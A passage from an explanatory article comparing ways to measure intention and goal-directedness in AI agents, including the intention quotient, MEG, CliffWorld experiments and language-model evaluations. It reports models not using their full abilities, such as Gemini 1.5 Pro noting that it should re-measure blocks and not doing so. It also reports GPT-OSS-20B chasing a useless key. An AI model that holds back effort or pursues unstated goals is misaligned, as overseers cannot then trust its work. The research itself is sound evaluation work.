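| ignores the pedestrian | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 | not enough |
| drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | non-intentional |

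The scores fit the drivers' designs, but Cano Córdoba calls the thresholds arbitrary and says a thorough validation would compare the scores with people's judgements of the drivers. The drivers compared also don't include the hardest case, one with a harmless goal that it can reach only by a route that makes a collision as likely as possible.

Bob's fire is such a case. If his only alternative is to leave the garage alone, *P*min is 0 and *P*max is 1 for both the payout and the destruction of the car. His policy gives both a probability of 1, so both have a quotient of 1. If Alice parks further away and the fire reaches her car only 30 per cent of the time, the scope for the car falls to 0.3, but its quotient stays at 1 because starting the fire is still the most likely way to destroy it. The quotient falls only if Bob passes up a more reliable way to destroy the car. If setting fire to the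 car directly would have been certain to destroy it, the quotient would be 0.3.

A side effect can even score higher than the goal. Suppose Bob could have faked a burglary, which had a 0.9 chance of a payout, but chose the fire, which had a 0.7 chance, because he was less likely to go to jail for it. The payout now has a quotient of 0.7 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.78. The destruction of the car, which is again certain if he sets the fire, has a quotient of 1.

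Cano Córdoba accepts that the measure can classify faulty or negligent systems as intentional. For example, a car that misreads speed limits of 30 as 80 reliably speeds in slow zones. By this measure, it shows evidence of intending to speed, although it is trying to obey the signs. Cano Córdoba defends this result, arguing that other road users face the same danger as from a car that speeds on purpose. That danger is a reason to hold the manufacturer accountable, but it does not make speeding the car's aim. Because the measure does not account for beliefs, Cano Córdoba claims only that it provides evidence of intention.

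Low scores also need careful interpretation, because an agent's quotient for avoiding an outcome is always 1 minus its quotient for reaching it, as Cano Córdoba proves. If Bob leaves his garage alone because he is lazy, his quotient for sparing Alice's car is therefore 1, even though he never thought about the car.

### Goals as predictions

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better than random guessing we can predict the system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given utility function.

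A utility function alone does not predict a policy, because an agent can pursue the same goal well or badly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of expected utility that the agent could attain. For each level, they take the most random policy that attains it, which avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond its goal and its competence. The score of the actual policy π uses whichever of these model policies predicts it best:

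MEG(π) = the maximum, over model policies *m*, of the average under π of [log *m*(decision) − log(1 ÷ number of options)]

If there are several decisions, the terms in brackets are added up. In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model policy also does so 80 per cent of the time. Its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's position. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score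 could be made negative in such cases.

Doubling every utility does not change the score, and the score is zero for anything the agent cannot influence. But it does not distinguish Bob's aim from his side effect. We can predict with certainty that he will start the fire whether we assume he wants the payout or wants to destroy the car, so both goals score 0.69.

A side effect scores lower than the goal if the agent sometimes has to forgo the side effect to achieve the goal. Suppose a weather system sees reliable signs of rain on 90 per cent of days and always forecasts accordingly, and villagers cancel outdoor events whenever it forecasts rain. Assuming that the system aims to be accurate predicts every forecast, so that goal scores 0.69. Assuming that it aims to cause cancellations does not predict which days will get a dry forecast. The best model policy for that goal forecasts rain with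 probability 0.9 every day, which gives a score of 0.37. The scores differ only because there are dry days, on which an accurate forecast causes no cancellations.

For a means, the score behaves more like the counterfactual definitions. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions affect a target only through certain intermediate variables, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. The result allows any utility function over either set of variables.

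### Experiments on a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a small grid in which an agent tries to reach a goal square without the wind blowing it off a cliff. They calculated one score for the environment's actual reward and another for the utility function over positions that best predicted the agent's behaviour, which they searched for using a neural network.

In one experiment, the agent took some of its actions at random. The scores for its actual reward and for the utility function found by the search both fell as the share of random actions rose, from 2.4 and 26.1 at 10 per cent to 0.008 and 0.09 at 90 per cent. A utility function can therefore predict an agent's behaviour well without being its actual reward.

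In the other experiment, the agent followed an optimal policy while the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to four.

| Goal squares | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

More policies succeed when the goal is larger, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. The search over utility functions still found high scores because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted this better than the actual reward did. The measure can therefore give a narrower goal a higher score than the real one. The search can also miss the best function. With one goal square, the actual reward scored higher than the function the search found.

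The choice of variables also affects the result. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for producing its own actions if the utility function can be complicated enough. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very informative. An evaluator has to look at the text's effects on readers instead, and may miss a goal that involves an effect nobody thought to measure.

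### Agents as systems that would adapt

MEG grew out of the account of agency in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines an agent roughly as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. The paper also gives an algorithm for identifying agents from experimental data. Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition of intention similarly depends on whether a system changes its policy once an outcome is guaranteed.

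The algorithm needs a causal model with two kinds of variables. Ordinary variables describe what happens, such as where the mouse goes. Mechanism variables describe the rules behind these events, such as how likely the cheese is to be on the left. If the mouse's policy responds to changes in the relevant rules, the mouse is an agent.

MacDermott and colleagues object that nothing determines which variables count as mechanisms. They describe essentially the same mouse in two ways and show that the algorithm finds an agent only in the version with labelled mechanisms. They also wanted a method that was easier to apply and that measured the degree of goal-directedness instead of giving a yes or no. Measuring predictive accuracy does both, but it omits the experiment that could separate a goal from its side effects.

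Suppose a bell rings whenever the mouse gets the cheese. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 for both the cheese and the bell. An experimenter then rewires the bell to ring whenever the mouse goes left, wherever the cheese is, and gives the mouse time to learn this. If the mouse still goes to the cheese, its score for the bell falls to 0, because assuming that it wants the bell no longer helps predict which way it goes. If the mouse wanted the bell, it now always goes left, and its score for the cheese falls to 0 instead.

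MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish true goals from spurious ones that merely correlate with them, but leave this to future work. The intention quotient has its roots in the literature on belief-desire-intention agents, but its counterfactual scenarios make limited use of the same idea. They test whether a driver responds to a change in the road or the pedestrian, but not what the driver would do if its goal no longer required the harm.

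### Whether language models use their abilities

A low score can also reflect a lack of ability. The mouse that finds the cheese only 80 per cent of the time may have a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (best performance with the model's abilities − random performance)

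The formula resembles the intention quotient, but the upper limit is what this model could do, not what any policy could do. In one task, a model is asked to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10 per cent. The researchers test how well it can measure by asking it, in a separate task, to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulate which blocks it would have chosen if it had measured all of them that carefully. Suppose random pairs average 15 cm, the simulated choices 17 cm and the model's actual towers 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.75.

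In other tasks, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, build the towers despite distractions and randomly altered actions, and do all of this with blocks of unknown height. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three to five blocks and 30 runs per setting.

Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but appeared to fall somewhat short when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and started building without doing so. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed. The ranking of the models was similar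 across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model. These models are now well out of date, so the method is of more lasting interest than the ranking.

The evaluation assumes that models try harder on short tasks than on long ones. If a model is careless on both, the evaluation will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. A low goal-directedness score may mean that the model was pursuing another goal, such as finishing quickly, which developers may have trained it to do.

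The prompt states the model's goal, so the test was not designed to discover it. The test also would not distinguish the goal from a side effect. A taller tower casts a proportionally longer shadow, so the model in the example would still score 0.75 if performance were measured by the shadow's length.

### A key that opens nothing

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested an agent with a useless object that looks like a goal. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move through grids towards a goal square. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door, the key had no purpose, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its inefficient moves were towards the key.

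Arghal and colleagues also built grids with two equally short paths and put a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs, and its routes often differed from those it took through the same grid without a key. This comparison is more informative than a score for reaching the goal, because it shows whether changing one feature changes the behaviour. In the grids without a door, 97.2 per cent of the model's moves were optimal, so a measure of how well it pursued the stated goal would barely have reflected its tendency to pick up the key. The researchers suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

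An inefficient move may also be sensible if the agent is mistaken about where things are. To check this, Arghal and colleagues trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70 to 75 per cent of the squares correctly, and usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were optimal in the reconstructed one. They infer that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

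That inference needs caution, because the reconstructed grid explained the model's behaviour less well overall. About 83 per cent of moves were optimal in the reconstruction, compared with 87 per cent in the real grid. The match improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as optimal. It is also unclear whether the model uses the information the probe reads. In preliminary tests, altering single layers at the positions where the probe found the map did not change the model's moves.

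### What each method needs

| Method | What the evaluator needs | Where it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| intention quotient | an accurate model of the environment, the agent's policy and a suspected outcome | a fault or a side effect can score as high as an aim |
| MEG | the ability to run policies in the environment, and a candidate utility function or variables to search over | outcomes that always occur together get the same score, and unmeasured goals go unnoticed |
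| Everitt and colleagues' evaluation | a stated goal and a task that divides into separately testable parts | poor planning or a competing goal can look like a lack of effort |
| Arghal and colleagues' evaluation | tasks with known best moves, and access to the model's internal activity | the probe may find information that the model does not use |
| Kenton and colleagues' algorithm | experiments that change how actions affect the world, and a model that labels the mechanisms | the answer can depend on the labels |

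*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Behavioural measures depend on assumptions about what goals and agents are, and measures based on a network's internal states depend on how researchers interpret those states. Bob's scores support part of this argument, since they change with the alternatives in the comparison. But a score that depends on a researcher's choices can still be informative once those choices are fixed. After the experimenter rewires the bell, the direction the mouse runs is evidence to any observer about whether it wanted the cheese or the bell.
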